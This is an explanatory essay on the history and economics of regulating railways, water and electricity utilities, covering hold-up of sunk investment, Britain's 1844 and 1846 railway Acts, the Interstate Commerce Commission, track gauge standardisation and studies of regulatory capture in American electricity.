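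A company can also gain bargaining power from other businesses that depend on it. Eden and colleagues cite Bennett and Sharpe's 1979 study of foreign carmakers in Mexico, which found that the government's bargaining power was greatest when the carmakers wanted to enter the market. The carmakers gained power after they had built close relationships with local suppliers and dealers. This is the opposite of what Vernon predicted, and it supports the case for regulating early.

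Courts can take away much of what a regulator could gain from sunk investment. The US Supreme Court had accepted in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) that states could cap some private companies' prices, but in the 1890s it ruled that they couldn't set those prices unreasonably low. If a court insists on a full return for the investors, the waterworks must be allowed to earn $14 million, and the regulator can't take any of the $10 million. Foreign investors may also be able to go to international arbitration. The water company Azurix paid almost $440 million for a concession in the Argentine province of Buenos Aires in 1999. About two years later it decided to hand back the concession and go to arbitration, accusing the province of breaking its promises on prices and investment.

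Compensation claims can also make it expensive to restructure an old industry. *Deregulatory Takings and Breach of the Regulatory Contract* (Sidak and Spulber, 1996) appeared when American regulators were opening electricity and telephone networks to competitors. The existing companies had invested under what Sidak and Spulber called a regulatory contract. They had to serve everyone at controlled prices, and in exchange the government kept rivals out and gave them a chance to earn a fair return. Sidak and Spulber argued that if the government let rivals in but left the old duties in place, it would owe the companies for the income they lost.

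This argument for compensating investors is one side of a legal dispute. Investors who knew that the rules might change could have demanded a higher return from the start, in which case compensation would pay them twice for the same risk. American courts have also been more willing to order compensation when a government physically occupies property than when it adjusts economic rules for the common good. Where a claim succeeds, the government can still change the rules, but delay has made the reform more expensive because it must pay compensation that it would not have owed before anyone had invested.

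Investors can also anticipate hold-up. If they think there is an even chance that the government will cut the waterworks' revenue to $4 million after construction, a promise of $14 million is worth only $9 million to them on average, and they won't build. The government would have to promise $24 million to bring the average to $14 million. Prices high enough to raise that much are hard to defend to voters. Argentina raised telephone charges far above international levels before it privatised its telephone companies. After the sale, it broke its promise to link charges to inflation.

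Spiller, in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*, recounts that after Jamaica's independence in 1962 the government told the private telephone company to expect a less favourable licence and no more price increases. The company's owner stopped investing. When Jamaica later privatised its telephones, it gave up in advance much of the leverage it would otherwise have had in order to get its network. It offered a long monopoly licence with a high assured return and left its regulator very little discretion. Spiller and Sampson, in *Regulation, institutions and commitment*, defend this arrangement as a second-best solution and report that telephone service became much better.

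The problem exists in rich countries too. *Dynamic Natural Monopoly Regulation* (Lim and Yurukoglu, 2018) found that American electricity distributors invest too little in equipment that prevents power cuts, and that they would invest more if regulators could commit to future policy. But investors don't always need a constitutional guarantee. *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) reports that investment jumped in the United Kingdom, which had no such guarantee. British regulation relied on licences that worked like contracts, and the country had a long tradition of independent courts.

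### Which side has the stronger threat?

A government has more leverage over a company whose assets can't be moved. If the waterworks' pumps could earn $3 million a year elsewhere, the company would leave once its revenue fell below $7 million, so the regulator could take only $7 million instead of $10 million. Investors choose technologies with this in mind. Spiller notes that private telephone companies in eastern Europe and Africa moved quickly into mobile networks, which need less sunk investment than fixed lines, partly because customers buy their own handsets.

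Even a company with immovable assets can take its next investment elsewhere. Foreign oil companies couldn't move Canada's oilfields, but they helped defeat its National Energy Program in the 1980s by moving their drilling rigs abroad, cancelling new projects and getting the American government to take their side. Governments therefore have most leverage over a finished network that needs little new money. Spiller and Tommasi expect governments to be most tempted to exploit that leverage where the courts are also weak and politicians are worried about the next election.

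Substitutes can help either the government or the company. A government that can find another operator doesn't need to fear losing the current one, which is why a simple mine is an easier target than a car factory whose designs change every few years. But finding a replacement can take time. The Argentine province of Tucumán fell out with its private water company two years into their contract and ended the concession, but the company kept running the service for another year before a federal agency took over. Customers may have alternatives too. In Chicago in 1870, kerosene lamps gave cheaper light than gas, so few households would have missed the gas company.

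The balance also depends on who would suffer first if the service stopped. A town without water is in trouble within a day, while a large company can survive for months without the town's payments. This is one reason governments often forbid utilities to stop serving customers without permission. Governments find it much harder to stop a company from putting off repairs and new equipment, and customers may not notice for years. In La Paz, Bolivia, the private electricity company almost stopped investing in 1984, the year it was due to start negotiating a new licence with the city. It had no licence by 1990, and when the mayor granted one in 1991, the city council immediately revoked it. In 1992 La Paz still had the lowest average electricity prices in Bolivia, so its politicians had little reason yet to regret the dispute.

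## What did early and late railway regulation achieve?

Britain and the United States both left railways mainly to private companies, which needed a legislature's permission to build because they had to take other people's land. Both countries tried to regulate the companies early and again decades later. In 1844 the British government obtained an option to buy new railways, but it never used it. The strongest American railway law of the period came in 1906, when the network had more than 200,000 miles of line.

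The first British rules failed because Parliament misunderstood the technology. It treated railways like toll roads, where the company would own the track and anyone could run trains on it for a fixed maximum toll. Parliament didn't cap fares because it expected competition between trains to keep them down. According to Bailey's *Railway regulation in 19th Century Britain* (2003), a parliamentary committee found in 1839 that this arrangement wasn't working. Rival operators couldn't practically get water for their engines or use the stations, and safety required one company to control all the trains on a line.

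Some people foresaw the problem, so this mistake was not simply the result of early ignorance, as Collingridge's dilemma would suggest. In 1836 James Morrison, a member of Parliament, pointed out that canals had already become local monopolies. He also expected traffic to grow and engines to improve, so that a fair charge in 1836 would soon be far too high. He proposed that every new railway Act let Parliament revise the company's charges periodically, but Parliament did not adopt the idea.

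### Britain's option to buy

By 1844 companies were asking Parliament to approve new lines that would extend the existing 2,000 miles by half. William Gladstone, the minister responsible for trade, took the opportunity to attach conditions. Under the *Railway Regulation Act 1844*, which the Irish Statute Book reproduces, new passenger companies had to run at least one cheap train in each direction every weekday. It had to average 12 miles an hour, serve every station, charge third-class passengers no more than a penny a mile, and carry them in covered carriages with seats. Companies could be fined £20 a day for refusing to comply, but they paid no tax on the cheap trains' fares.

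The duty also applied to any older company that went back to Parliament for new powers. Most companies were extending their lines in these years, so they had to accept cheap trains in order to grow. The rule lasted, and Parliament required more cheap trains in 1883.

Fares from the 1850s suggest that the penny limit mattered. Edwin Chadwick, a social reformer, compared average fares per mile in England, France, Belgium, Prussia and Austria. Third-class passengers paid 0.87 pence in England and between 0.65 and 0.84 pence elsewhere. First-class passengers, whose fares the penny limit did not cover, paid 2.01 pence in England and between 1.33 and 1.55 pence elsewhere. Chadwick wanted the state to auction the right to run railways, so he had a motive to make English fares look bad. English lines had also cost about 50% more per mile to build than French ones. But neither his motive nor the building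 costs explain why the gap between English and continental fares was so much smaller in third class.

Gladstone's other conditions gave the Treasury two powers over a new line once it had been authorised for about 21 years, which meant January 1866 at the earliest. The Treasury could cut the line's charges if its profits had averaged at least 10% of shareholders' capital over three years. It could also buy the line, whatever its profits, for 25 times the average annual profit.

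These terms were generous to shareholders. Suppose a railway with £1 million of capital earned £120,000 a year. The Treasury could set lower fares that it expected to reduce the profit to £100,000. If the profit then fell to £80,000, taxpayers would have to pay the company the £20,000 difference, and cover any further shortfall for as long as the new fares lasted. The purchase price also favoured shareholders. A railway earning £40,000 a year would cost £1 million, and its owners could ask arbitrators for more if they thought its prospects were good.

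The Treasury couldn't use either power until Parliament had passed another Act to provide the money. Parliament could have passed a law to buy the railways at any time, so the 1844 Act added very little to the government's legal authority. Its main value was to warn investors in new lines, who could hardly complain of a broken promise if the state later bought them out on the published terms.

Gladstone, then in charge of the Treasury, tried to revive the idea in 1865 by persuading the prime minister to set up a royal commission on railways. Bailey describes why the commission decided in 1867 that the option was unworkable. Parliament had exempted lines authorised before 1844, so the government would have been buying pieces of a network. The Act required proper accounts for the last three years, but the companies' accounts were incomplete and used different methods, so nobody could work out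 which lines had earned 10%. The commission showed no interest in prosecuting the companies. Railways were by then earning only about 4% on average, so few lines would have qualified for a cut in charges anyway.

Political support was missing too. Many MPs were railway directors, and many others thought it wrong to change the terms on which shareholders had invested. Parliamentary rules stopped MPs from voting directly for their own interests, but MPs could trade votes. *Private Benefits, Public Vices*, a study of Parliament during the railway boom of the 1840s, attributes nearly a quarter of the railway bills that passed to vote trading. Even William Galt, who had campaigned for state ownership, told the royal commission that compulsory purchase of £400–500 million of railway property was out of the question.

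Bailey concludes that Gladstone's plan might have worked if Parliament had passed it twenty years earlier, before any track existed. This seems too optimistic. The United Kingdom had about 13,000 miles of railway by 1865, most of it authorised after Gladstone's Act of 1844, so the Act came early enough to cover most of the network. A similar law in 1824 would still have needed reliable accounts, money and a willing Parliament.

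Later governments achieved more, and gave the railway companies less warning. In 1894 Parliament made companies justify any increase above the rates they had charged at the end of 1892, which kept many freight rates down for nearly twenty years. In 1948 the government took over the railways under a new law, without using the 1844 option to buy them. Both times, Britain depended on its railways far more than it had in 1844.

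### American regulation, from charters to the Hepburn Act

American states first regulated railways by writing conditions into their charters, the laws that created each company. Some charters set maximum rates, but legislators didn't know how far costs would fall, so many of these limits soon had no effect. The limits were hard to change because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1819 that a charter was a contract. States responded by reserving the right to amend new charters, but they lacked the authority to correct mistakes in charters where they had not reserved it.

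In the early 1870s farmers and merchants in the Midwest complained that railways charged high rates wherever they had no competition. Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed the Granger laws, named after the Grange, a farmers' organisation. Some set maximum rates and others created commissions to set them. Two large railways told Wisconsin's governor in 1874 that they would not obey, and the state's supreme court ordered them to comply.

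The states had legal authority to regulate railways but could not keep political support for regulation. Railway companies stopped building in Wisconsin and blamed the law, although a financial panic in 1873 had halted construction across the country. Towns still hoping for a railway had reason to worry. Minnesota repealed its rate limits in 1875, Wisconsin in 1876 and Iowa in 1878.

The Supreme Court's approval therefore came too late for two of the four states. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the court upheld a limit on what Chicago's grain warehouses could charge. In related cases decided the same day, it let states limit railway charges too, and it let them regulate journeys that crossed their borders until Congress acted.

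The court withdrew that second permission in *Wabash, St. Louis & Pacific Railway v. Illinois* (1886). The Wabash railway had charged 15 cents per hundred pounds to carry goods to New York from Peoria, Illinois, and 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer. Illinois had banned such differences, but the court ruled that states couldn't regulate interstate journeys, so only Congress could.

Congress filled this gap within four months. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required rates to be "reasonable and just", restricted charging more for a shorter journey than for a longer one, and made railways publish their rates. It also banned pooling, in which competing railways agreed to share traffic or revenue. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce these rules, but the commission had to go to court when a railway ignored its orders.

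The courts gradually weakened the law. The commission had assumed that after finding a rate unreasonable, it could order a lower one for the future. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the commission that power. In another case that year, the court ruled that competition at the more distant town could justify a higher charge for the shorter journey, which left the rule against such charges with little effect. Railways won 15 of the 16 commission cases that the Supreme Court decided between 1887 and 1905.

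By then the commission had years of experience with railway rates, and public support for regulation was growing as railways merged and rates stopped falling. The commission still lacked authority, which Congress gave it in the Hepburn Act of 1906. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 346 votes to 7. After a complaint, the commission could now set a maximum rate that took effect unless a court stopped it. It could also tell railways how to keep their accounts, which gave it the kind of information that the British commission had lacked in 1867. In 1910 Congress let the commission suspend rate increases while it investigated them.

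The United States had about 53,000 miles of railway in 1870 and about 224,000 in 1906. The federal government had much more leverage over rates in 1906 than in 1870, but the delay was expensive for shippers who had needed help in the 1870s. Most of the delay came from disputes about which government had power over rates and how much, not from the difficulty of altering a working railway.

### What happened to rates

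The commission's statistics show the average amount railways earned for carrying one ton of freight one mile. The last column is that figure divided by the change in wholesale prices since 1890.

| Year | Average rate per ton-mile | Wholesale prices (1890 = 100) | Rate at 1890 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 0.94 cents | 100 | 0.94 cents |
| 1900 | 0.73 cents | 100 | 0.73 cents |
| 1906 | 0.75 cents | 110 | 0.68 cents |
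| 1914 | 0.73 cents | 121 | 0.60 cents |

Rates fell fastest in the 1890s, when the commission was losing in court. They had also fallen before Congress acted, from about 1.9 cents in 1870 to about 1 cent in 1887, although more than half of that drop reflected a general fall in prices. Larger trains, steel rails and competition can explain much of the long decline, so falling rates after a law are poor evidence that the law worked.

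After 1906 the commission probably influenced rates mainly by preventing increases. The railways faced rising wages and other costs, and asked for general rate increases in 1910 and 1913. The commission refused the first request and initially granted only part of the second. In 1900 it would have had no power to stop either increase.

An average rate also doesn't show the differences in what customers were charged, which had caused most of the anger. Suppose a railway charges one town 15 cents and another 25 cents, and a new law makes it charge both 20 cents. If the towns ship the same amount, the average stays at 20 cents, but the second town pays a fifth less.

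### Did the railways want federal regulation?

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* (1965) that railway executives were among the main supporters of federal control. Their private agreements to keep rates up repeatedly collapsed because each company could gain traffic by secretly undercutting the others. A federal commission could protect the railways from both this rate-cutting and state legislatures.

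Kolko relied heavily on what executives and their lawyers said at the time. In 1884 a vice-president of the Pennsylvania Railroad told Congress that most railways would be delighted to have a commission set their rates if it guaranteed them 6% dividends. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised the president of another company not to try to abolish the commission, because he thought it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while doing very little supervising. Railways also supported the Elkins Act of 1903, which strengthened the ban on secret discounts, because large customers had been using their size to demand them.

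Kolko's critics replied that railways did not get the law they wanted in 1887. Many executives had hoped Congress would legalise pooling and make pool agreements enforceable, but Congress banned pooling. The historian Edward Purcell showed in 1967 that merchants, manufacturers and railway managers disagreed among themselves about regulation, so no single group could have dictated the Act. The economist Robert Harbeson argued the same year that ending secret discounts also helped small shippers. Railway support for a rule therefore doesn't prove that the rule harmed the public.

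Poole and Rosenthal argue that the general left–right positions of members of Congress predict their votes on railway regulation better than their constituents' economic interests do. If so, the 1887 Act was less of a bargain between railways and shippers than either side of the debate tends to assume.

Research on prices partly supports Kolko's account of the early years. The economist Paul MacAvoy found that the new law helped railways between Chicago and the east coast keep their grain rates steady until the courts weakened the commission. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, describes a cartel of southern railways and steamship companies that survived the ban on pooling by fining members who undercut its prices. The cartel stopped circulating traffic records after Congress passed a general law against cartels in 1890, and had dissolved by 1897.

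Kolko's thesis is much weaker for the years after 1906. Albro Martin's *Enterprise Denied* (1971) argues that the commission held rates so low that railways could no longer raise enough money for new track and equipment. Martin was sympathetic to the railways and may have exaggerated the harm, but the commission's refusal to allow rate increases is hard to reconcile with the claim that it served them. Railways may have welcomed a weak commission in 1887 without expecting Congress to strengthen it. Judging whether regulators are generally captured also requires evidence from other industries.

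### Track gauge as a test of lock-in

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a better test of lock-in than the typewriter keyboard, because many countries and companies faced the same choice. Trains built for one gauge can't normally run on another, so each railway has a strong reason to match its neighbours. *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert, 2001) traces the most common gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, to the coal lines near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson had worked. Stephenson used almost the same gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, and other engineers copied it. Most railway engineers now think a slightly wider gauge would be a little better.

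Puffert adapted Brian Arthur's model, in which newcomers choose between two networks, by placing railways on a grid. The gauge of each new line depends on both its engineer's preference and the gauge of the lines next to it. In simulations, regions usually settled on a single gauge, but neighbouring regions often settled on different ones, much as happened in Britain and North America.

Britain's main exception was the Great Western Railway, whose engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, chose a gauge of 7 feet for speed and stability. Goods had to change trains wherever the two gauges met. The *Railway Regulation (Gauge) Act, 1846* set the gauge for new passenger lines at 4 feet 8½ inches in Britain and 5 feet 3 inches in Ireland. A company that broke the rule faced a penalty of £10 per mile per day, or £365,000 a year for a 100-mile line.

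But Parliament exempted existing lines and any line whose own Act specified a different gauge. The Act did not force the Great Western to convert, according to the Science Museum Group. The company added a third rail to some routes so that both kinds of train could use them, and gradually converted its network from about 1868. It finished over a weekend in May 1892. The Friends of the National Railway Museum say 4,200 men converted the final 171 miles, while the Broad Gauge Society's *The GWR broad gauge conversion of May 20th & 21st 1892* gives 4,700 men and 177 miles.

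The Gauge Act limited the spread of broad gauge but left existing broad-gauge lines in place, and they survived for another 46 years. The Great Western eventually chose to give them up because moving goods between trains was expensive and the company was losing traffic.

American companies solved a larger version of the problem with little government help. Puffert's *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* (2000) identifies nine regions with their own standard gauges in the 1860s. It calculates the average share of the continent's network that a train could reach without a change of gauge. If 60% of the track formed one connected network and the other 40% formed another, the share would be 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. The actual share rose from 18% in 1865 to 68% in 1885 and 90% in 1890.

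The largest single change came in the South, where most railways used a 5-foot gauge. A railway in the middle of the region that converted alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours, so in early 1886 the companies agreed to convert together. Over about 36 hours on 31 May and 1 June, workers moved one rail 3 inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. The new gauge was half an inch wider than the national standard, close enough for trains to use both.

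Gross estimates that converting the gauge cost at least $1.2 million, or about $92 a mile, while Puffert cites an estimate of $150 a mile, or nearly $2 million. One company spent about 1.6 times what the difference in gauge had directly cost it each year, so the change would have paid for itself in less than two years. Conversion was cheap because workers could leave the roadbed alone, which had accounted for most of the cost of building a railway.

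The southern companies could coordinate so well partly because most of them belonged to the cartel that Gross studied. Records for 52 routes show that on the shorter ones, where the break in gauge had mattered most, railways' share of freight rose from 40% to 56% at the expense of steamships. The total amount of freight didn't change noticeably. Customers got better railway service, but the cartel didn't lower its rates, so the companies kept the savings. The new federal commission might have changed that if it could have set rates.

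Gross suggests that the South might not have converted when it did, or on the same scale, without a cartel or mergers. Railways elsewhere found other ways to coordinate. The Pennsylvania Railroad leased lines across Ohio and changed their gauge, and two American companies helped pay for a third rail on a Canadian line that connected their networks.

An early government standard would not necessarily have done better. Canadian legislators had seen Britain's troubles and in 1851 imposed a single gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. In 1872 the Grand Trunk, one of Canada's largest railways, concluded that the wider track had brought none of the expected technical benefits and was adding to its costs. It converted its main routes to the American standard over about a year. The legislators had foreseen that Canada would need a common gauge, but not that so much of its traffic would cross the American border.

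Converting early mattered where networks would later become expensive to change. The Netherlands and the German state of Baden had chosen wide gauges but converted in the 1850s, while their networks were still small. Spain and Russia exchanged little traffic with the rest of Europe until their networks were much larger, and they never converted. Puffert cites an estimate of $5 billion for converting Spain's network. During routine maintenance, Spanish railway workers have been installing concrete sleepers that can hold rails at either gauge, which will make a future conversion cheaper.

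## Does regulating early hand an industry to its incumbents?

Some railway executives welcomed federal regulation in the 1880s because they hoped it would protect them from competition. The economist George Stigler built a general theory on such behaviour in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself, and that the regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit."

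The theory depends on who has a reason to lobby. Suppose a rule that keeps out competitors lets an electricity company charge each of its million customers an extra $10 a year. The company gains $10 million a year, so it can afford to spend heavily on lawyers and campaign contributions to get the rule. For a customer, saving $10 isn't worth an afternoon spent fighting it. Legislators therefore hear mostly from the company. Stigler thought established firms would usually prefer limits on new competitors to cash subsidies, because new competitors would enter to claim a share of the cash.

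Early regulation looks risky because many of the firms that might later challenge the incumbents don't exist yet, so they can't object to a rule that shuts them out.

The political scientist Marver Bernstein had given a different account in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He thought that public anger creates an agency, which starts out aggressive but inexperienced. Once the public loses interest, the agency settles into a routine and tries to get along with the firms it regulates. Eventually it mainly protects them. If Bernstein was right, an agency founded early will already be in decline by the time most people depend on the technology.

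Critics can apply both theories too freely, since almost any rule benefits some firm. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued that anyone who alleges capture should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry deliberately did something that could plausibly have caused the move. They also distinguished strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefits of regulation.

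### Why Samuel Insull asked for regulation

American electricity is a good test of these theories because the states created commissions at different times. The states also regulated it fairly early. About 8% of homes had electricity in 1907, when the main wave of state laws began, and about 35% did in 1920, when the wave was nearly over.

Before then, an electricity company needed a franchise from the city to run wires along its streets. Many cities granted several franchises for the same area so that companies would compete. Chicago had about 20 competing electricity companies in 1892, when Samuel Insull, Thomas Edison's former secretary, took over one of them.

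In June 1898 Insull asked the industry's trade association to support regulation. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *1898's Historic Speech* reprints his argument that competition "frightens the investor" and so makes companies pay a very high price for capital. He wanted each territory to have a single company, with a public body setting its prices at cost plus a reasonable profit.

The saving could be large because electricity companies needed so much capital. A company that owed $10 million would pay $800,000 a year in interest at 8%, but $600,000 at 6%. If it sold 50 million kilowatt-hours a year, the lower rate would save 0.4 cents on each, when the average price was a little over 3 cents.

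Most other executives still preferred dealing with cities. Bradley (1996), in *The Origins of Political Electricity*, argues that the spread of municipal ownership changed their minds. Cities and towns owned 728 electricity systems in 1900 and 1,534 in 1910, though most were small. In 1907 a committee of the trade association, led by Insull, warned that the public would demand municipal ownership unless regulation replaced competition. The National Civic Federation, whose members came from business, unions and universities, endorsed regulated monopoly the same year. John Commons, an economist who had worked with Insull on the federation's study, drafted a law for Wisconsin that many other states copied. The law let a commission set prices and required new companies to get a certificate from it before entering the market.

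Massachusetts began regulating electricity in 1887, with limited powers. New York followed in 1905, Wisconsin and Georgia in 1907, and three more states by 1910. *Capture or contract?* (Lyon and Wilson, 2012) counts another 22 between 1911 and 1915. Other historians' dates differ by a year or two, partly because some states started with a weak commission and strengthened it later.

Bradley thinks Insull's campaign undermines the claim that electricity was a natural monopoly. If one company could serve a city most cheaply, it would beat its competitors without help from the law. Customers also seemed to benefit from competition, since Chicago's price fell from 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1892 to 10 cents in 1897.

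Bradley, who ran a free-market research institute, does not account for the possibility that a company with nothing to fear from competitors may still fear hold-up by a city council. Price wars could also be brief. *Regime Change and Corruption* (Troesken 2006) reports that Chicago's gas companies merged within a few years of a price war in the late 1880s, and that gas rates rose by 25%.

The historian McDonald (1958) describes Insull more kindly, as a realist who saw that a monopoly would have to accept public control. But Insull also said that if state regulation failed, he would rather have cities own the utilities than go back to competing franchises. This suggests he feared competitors at least as much as politicians.

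Insull was pleased with the early results. Commissions approved about 90% of requests for higher rates in 1917. Wartime inflation was raising costs, however, so impartial commissions might also have approved most of them. His campaign is good evidence that the industry wanted these commissions but, as with the railways, it doesn't show whether customers were worse off because of them.

### Prices and profits

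In *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962), Stigler and Claire Friedland used census figures to compare electricity rates in states with and without regulatory commissions, allowing for other differences between the states. Neither rates nor profits were significantly lower in the states with commissions, so regulation seemed to have achieved very little.

But Lyon and Wilson report that Friedland later found a mistake in the article, which had understated the effect on prices by a factor of about ten. Results in an essay by the economist Sam Peltzman in Chicago Booth Review (1993) imply that regulation cut prices by about a quarter and raised output by more than half. Even after the correction, the price effect was only marginally significant, so chance could plausibly have produced a difference of that size. The famous finding that regulation did nothing was therefore wrong, but the data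 were too noisy to establish that regulation had a large effect.

Comparing the two groups of states also assumes that prices didn't influence which states chose to regulate. Upadhyaya and Mixon (1995), in *Regulatory capture and the price of electricity*, dropped that assumption and tracked prices over time. They found that regulators tended to step in when prices, and therefore companies' profits, were falling, whereas customers would want them to step in when prices were rising.

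Gregg Jarrell pointed out another problem with the 1962 comparison. Cities still controlled franchises in the states without commissions, so Stigler and Friedland had compared two kinds of regulation. In *The Demand for State Regulation of the Electric Utility Industry* (1978), Jarrell examined which states had created commissions first. If legislators created them to protect customers from monopolies, states with high prices and profits should have acted first.

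Jarrell found that in 1912, electric utilities in states that were about to adopt regulation charged 46% less than utilities in states that adopted it later. Their gross profits were 38% lower and their output was 23% higher. Geddes reports in *A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation* that Jarrell also found that average prices rose by 25% and average profits by 40% after these states adopted regulation.

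Jarrell's 25% price increase is probably relative to other states, since Lyon and Wilson describe his result as a slower fall in prices. The average American price fell from 2.48 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1912 to 1.97 cents in 1917, a bigger drop than in either of the two previous five-year periods, even though many states created commissions in those years. If the 25% is relative, electricity in the early-adopting states was still about a third cheaper than in the others in 1917.

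Some of the increase might have happened without any commission. A company in a price war may charge too little to replace worn-out equipment, and its prices will go up once a competitor fails or is sold. The states that adopted commissions early started with unusually low prices, so their prices were the most likely to rise.

Another possible explanation is hold-up, meaning that cities may have been forcing companies to accept prices too low to repay their investors. Low prices and profits would then lead the companies to lobby for a state commission, and prices would rise once the commission stopped the cities. Stigler's theory predicts the same sequence, so we can't tell from price data alone which explanation is right.

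### Did companies need protection?

Hausman and Neufeld (2002), in *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation of Electric Utilities*, tested Insull's claim about the cost of capital. They used data on individual companies' bonds from 1910 to 1919 and found that state regulation reduced borrowing costs, but only slightly. Shareholders may have gained more, because companies pay bondholders first, which leaves shareholders with most of the risk. Hausman and Neufeld also found that companies in regulated states produced more electricity, which doesn't fit well with the theory that commissions helped them restrict supply.

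Other economists have used hazard models to study why some states adopted commissions sooner than others. These models estimate the chance that a state without a commission will create one in a given year, and how conditions in the state, such as its wealth, raise or lower that chance. If 40 states have no commission in January and 4 of them create one by December, the average chance for that year is 10%.

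*The Adoption of State Electricity Regulation* (Knittel, 2006) found that states regulated electricity sooner if they were wealthier, were short of generating capacity or had fewer homes with electricity. People still waiting for a connection had good reason to want regulation that encouraged companies to build. States with a lot of industry or coal mining also regulated sooner, so organised interests probably mattered too.

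Neufeld (2008), in *Corruption, Quasi-Rents, and the Regulation of Electric Utilities*, concluded that the pattern in which states adopted regulatory commissions fits protecting existing investments better than creating monopoly profits. States with more generating capacity per person, where cities had more to gain by squeezing utilities that had already invested, adopted commissions earlier. This can be consistent with Knittel's finding about shortages, because a rich industrial state may have a lot of capacity per person and still need more.

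Neither study measures what the commissions did once they existed. Legislators may have hoped to encourage investment and been disappointed.

In *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation*, a review of Neufeld's article, Giberson asked why protection from cities had to come with a monopoly. A state could have stopped cities from mistreating electricity companies while still letting those companies compete. Neufeld's theory explains why companies wanted a different regulator, but Stigler's better explains why they also wanted exclusive territories.

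Giberson also asked what stopped the states themselves from exploiting the companies. Part of the answer may be that a state had more to lose than a city with only one electricity company. A state commission regulated many companies, and if it forced one to accept ruinously low prices, investors would worry about the others and the whole state might struggle to get new power stations.

### Investment as a test

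Lyon and Wilson realised that investment could help distinguish capture from protection. Both can raise prices, but they should have opposite effects on how much companies build.

Suppose a company spends 2 cents to supply each kilowatt-hour of electricity. A town would buy 100 million kilowatt-hours a year at 3 cents, or 80 million at 4 cents. The company's annual profit would be $1 million at 3 cents and $1.6 million at 4 cents. If a captured commission lets the company charge 4 cents, it will sell less electricity and need less equipment.

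Now suppose the company expects the city to cut its price after construction, so it builds only enough to supply 60 million kilowatt-hours. It may build more if it trusts a commission to allow 4 cents.

| What the commission does | Price before | Price after | Capacity before (million kWh a year) | Capacity after (million kWh a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the company | 3 cents | 4 cents | 100 | 80 |
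| Protects its investment | 3 cents | 4 cents | 60 | 80 |

Lyon and Wilson measured how fast private companies' generating capacity grew in each state, using the censuses of the electricity industry that the government took every five years from 1902 to 1937. They treated a commission as effective three years after the state passed its law. They allowed for the growth of cities and manufacturing, and for each state's existing capacity, because a state with plenty of power stations needs fewer new ones.

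Under city regulation, private capacity grew by an average of about 120% every five years. Lyon and Wilson estimate that state regulation reduced that figure by 46 percentage points. Their estimate allows for permanent differences between states, in effect comparing each state with itself before and after state regulation. A simple comparison without that adjustment showed almost no effect on investment. In a version where the effect could vary with population growth, the reduction was 51 points for a typical state.

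Such a reduction adds up over several decades. Lyon and Wilson calculated that the average regulated state would have had 75% more private capacity in 1937 if cities had stayed in charge. They put the figure at 195% for fast-growing California and only 2% for New Hampshire. They concluded that capture had outweighed any protection the commissions gave investors.

The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The California estimate implies that companies would have built almost three times as much capacity by the later years of the Depression, which is hard to believe. The 46-point estimate was significant only at the 10% level, the loosest of the usual standards. Few states still lacked a commission by the 1930s, so Lyon and Wilson's method relied heavily on comparing regulated states with one another. That can distort the estimate if regulation's effects build up over time.

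Lower investment can also be beneficial if it reflects less duplication. Two companies serving the same streets might each keep a spare 10-megawatt generator in case of a breakdown. If one company replaces them, it may need only one spare, so capacity falls by 10 megawatts without hurting anyone. Lyon and Wilson partly answered this objection by showing that output also grew more slowly, which savings on spare equipment wouldn't explain. But that finding conflicts with Hausman and Neufeld's.

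The fall in investment is surprising because state commissions usually let companies earn a fixed percentage of their investment, which should have encouraged them to overbuild. Jarrell suggested a possible explanation in a 1979 article, which found that companies under state regulation reported unusually high values for their assets. If a commission allows a return of 8%, a company that persuades it to value an old power station at an extra $1 million can collect another $80,000 a year without building anything.

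State commissions probably did favour the existing companies, but this looks more like weak capture than strong capture. The studies all compare state regulation with city regulation, so they can't show that customers would have been better off with no regulation. They also don't show that regulating early was the mistake, because much of the incumbents' protection came from exclusive territories, and a commission could have controlled prices without them.

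### How long does capture last?

Troesken argues that corruption, by which he means the illicit sale of political influence, grows under every system for running utilities until the public replaces that system with another. City franchises were an obvious opportunity for bribery. In Chicago in 1894, the promoters of a local railway paid four city council members $25,000 each for their votes. In the early 1900s many states let cities set utility prices directly, which gave politicians another decision to sell. In 1906, fifteen of San Francisco's sixteen supervisors took bribes from a gas company and set the price at 85 cents, after promising voters 75 cents.

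Troesken cites studies which found that state commissions kept rates well below monopoly levels between 1915 and 1940 while still allowing companies a fair return. The economist Thomas Moore estimated that by 1962 the commissions were keeping rates only about 3% below monopoly levels.

Hirsh and Sovacool describe how this could have happened. Newspapers and legislators lost interest in the commissions once the reform period before the First World War ended. Commissioners had little money to challenge the utilities' lawyers and consultants, and they enjoyed being associated with an industry whose prices kept falling. Bernstein described a similar decline. However, Lyon and Wilson's evidence suggests that the commissions were already holding back investment during the years Troesken considers good for them, so historians disagree about when the decline began.

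Troesken's most striking evidence comes from water companies. New Orleans bought its private water company in 1908, filtered the water and extended the mains. The city's typhoid rate then began a lasting decline. But in many American cities, politicians later gave jobs at the water company to their supporters and kept prices too low to pay for repairs. In Argentina, where city water companies had similar problems, Galiani, Gertler and Schargrodsky found that infant mortality fell by as much as 25% after privatisation. Troesken concludes that breaking up corrupt relationships matters more than whether public or private ownership follows.

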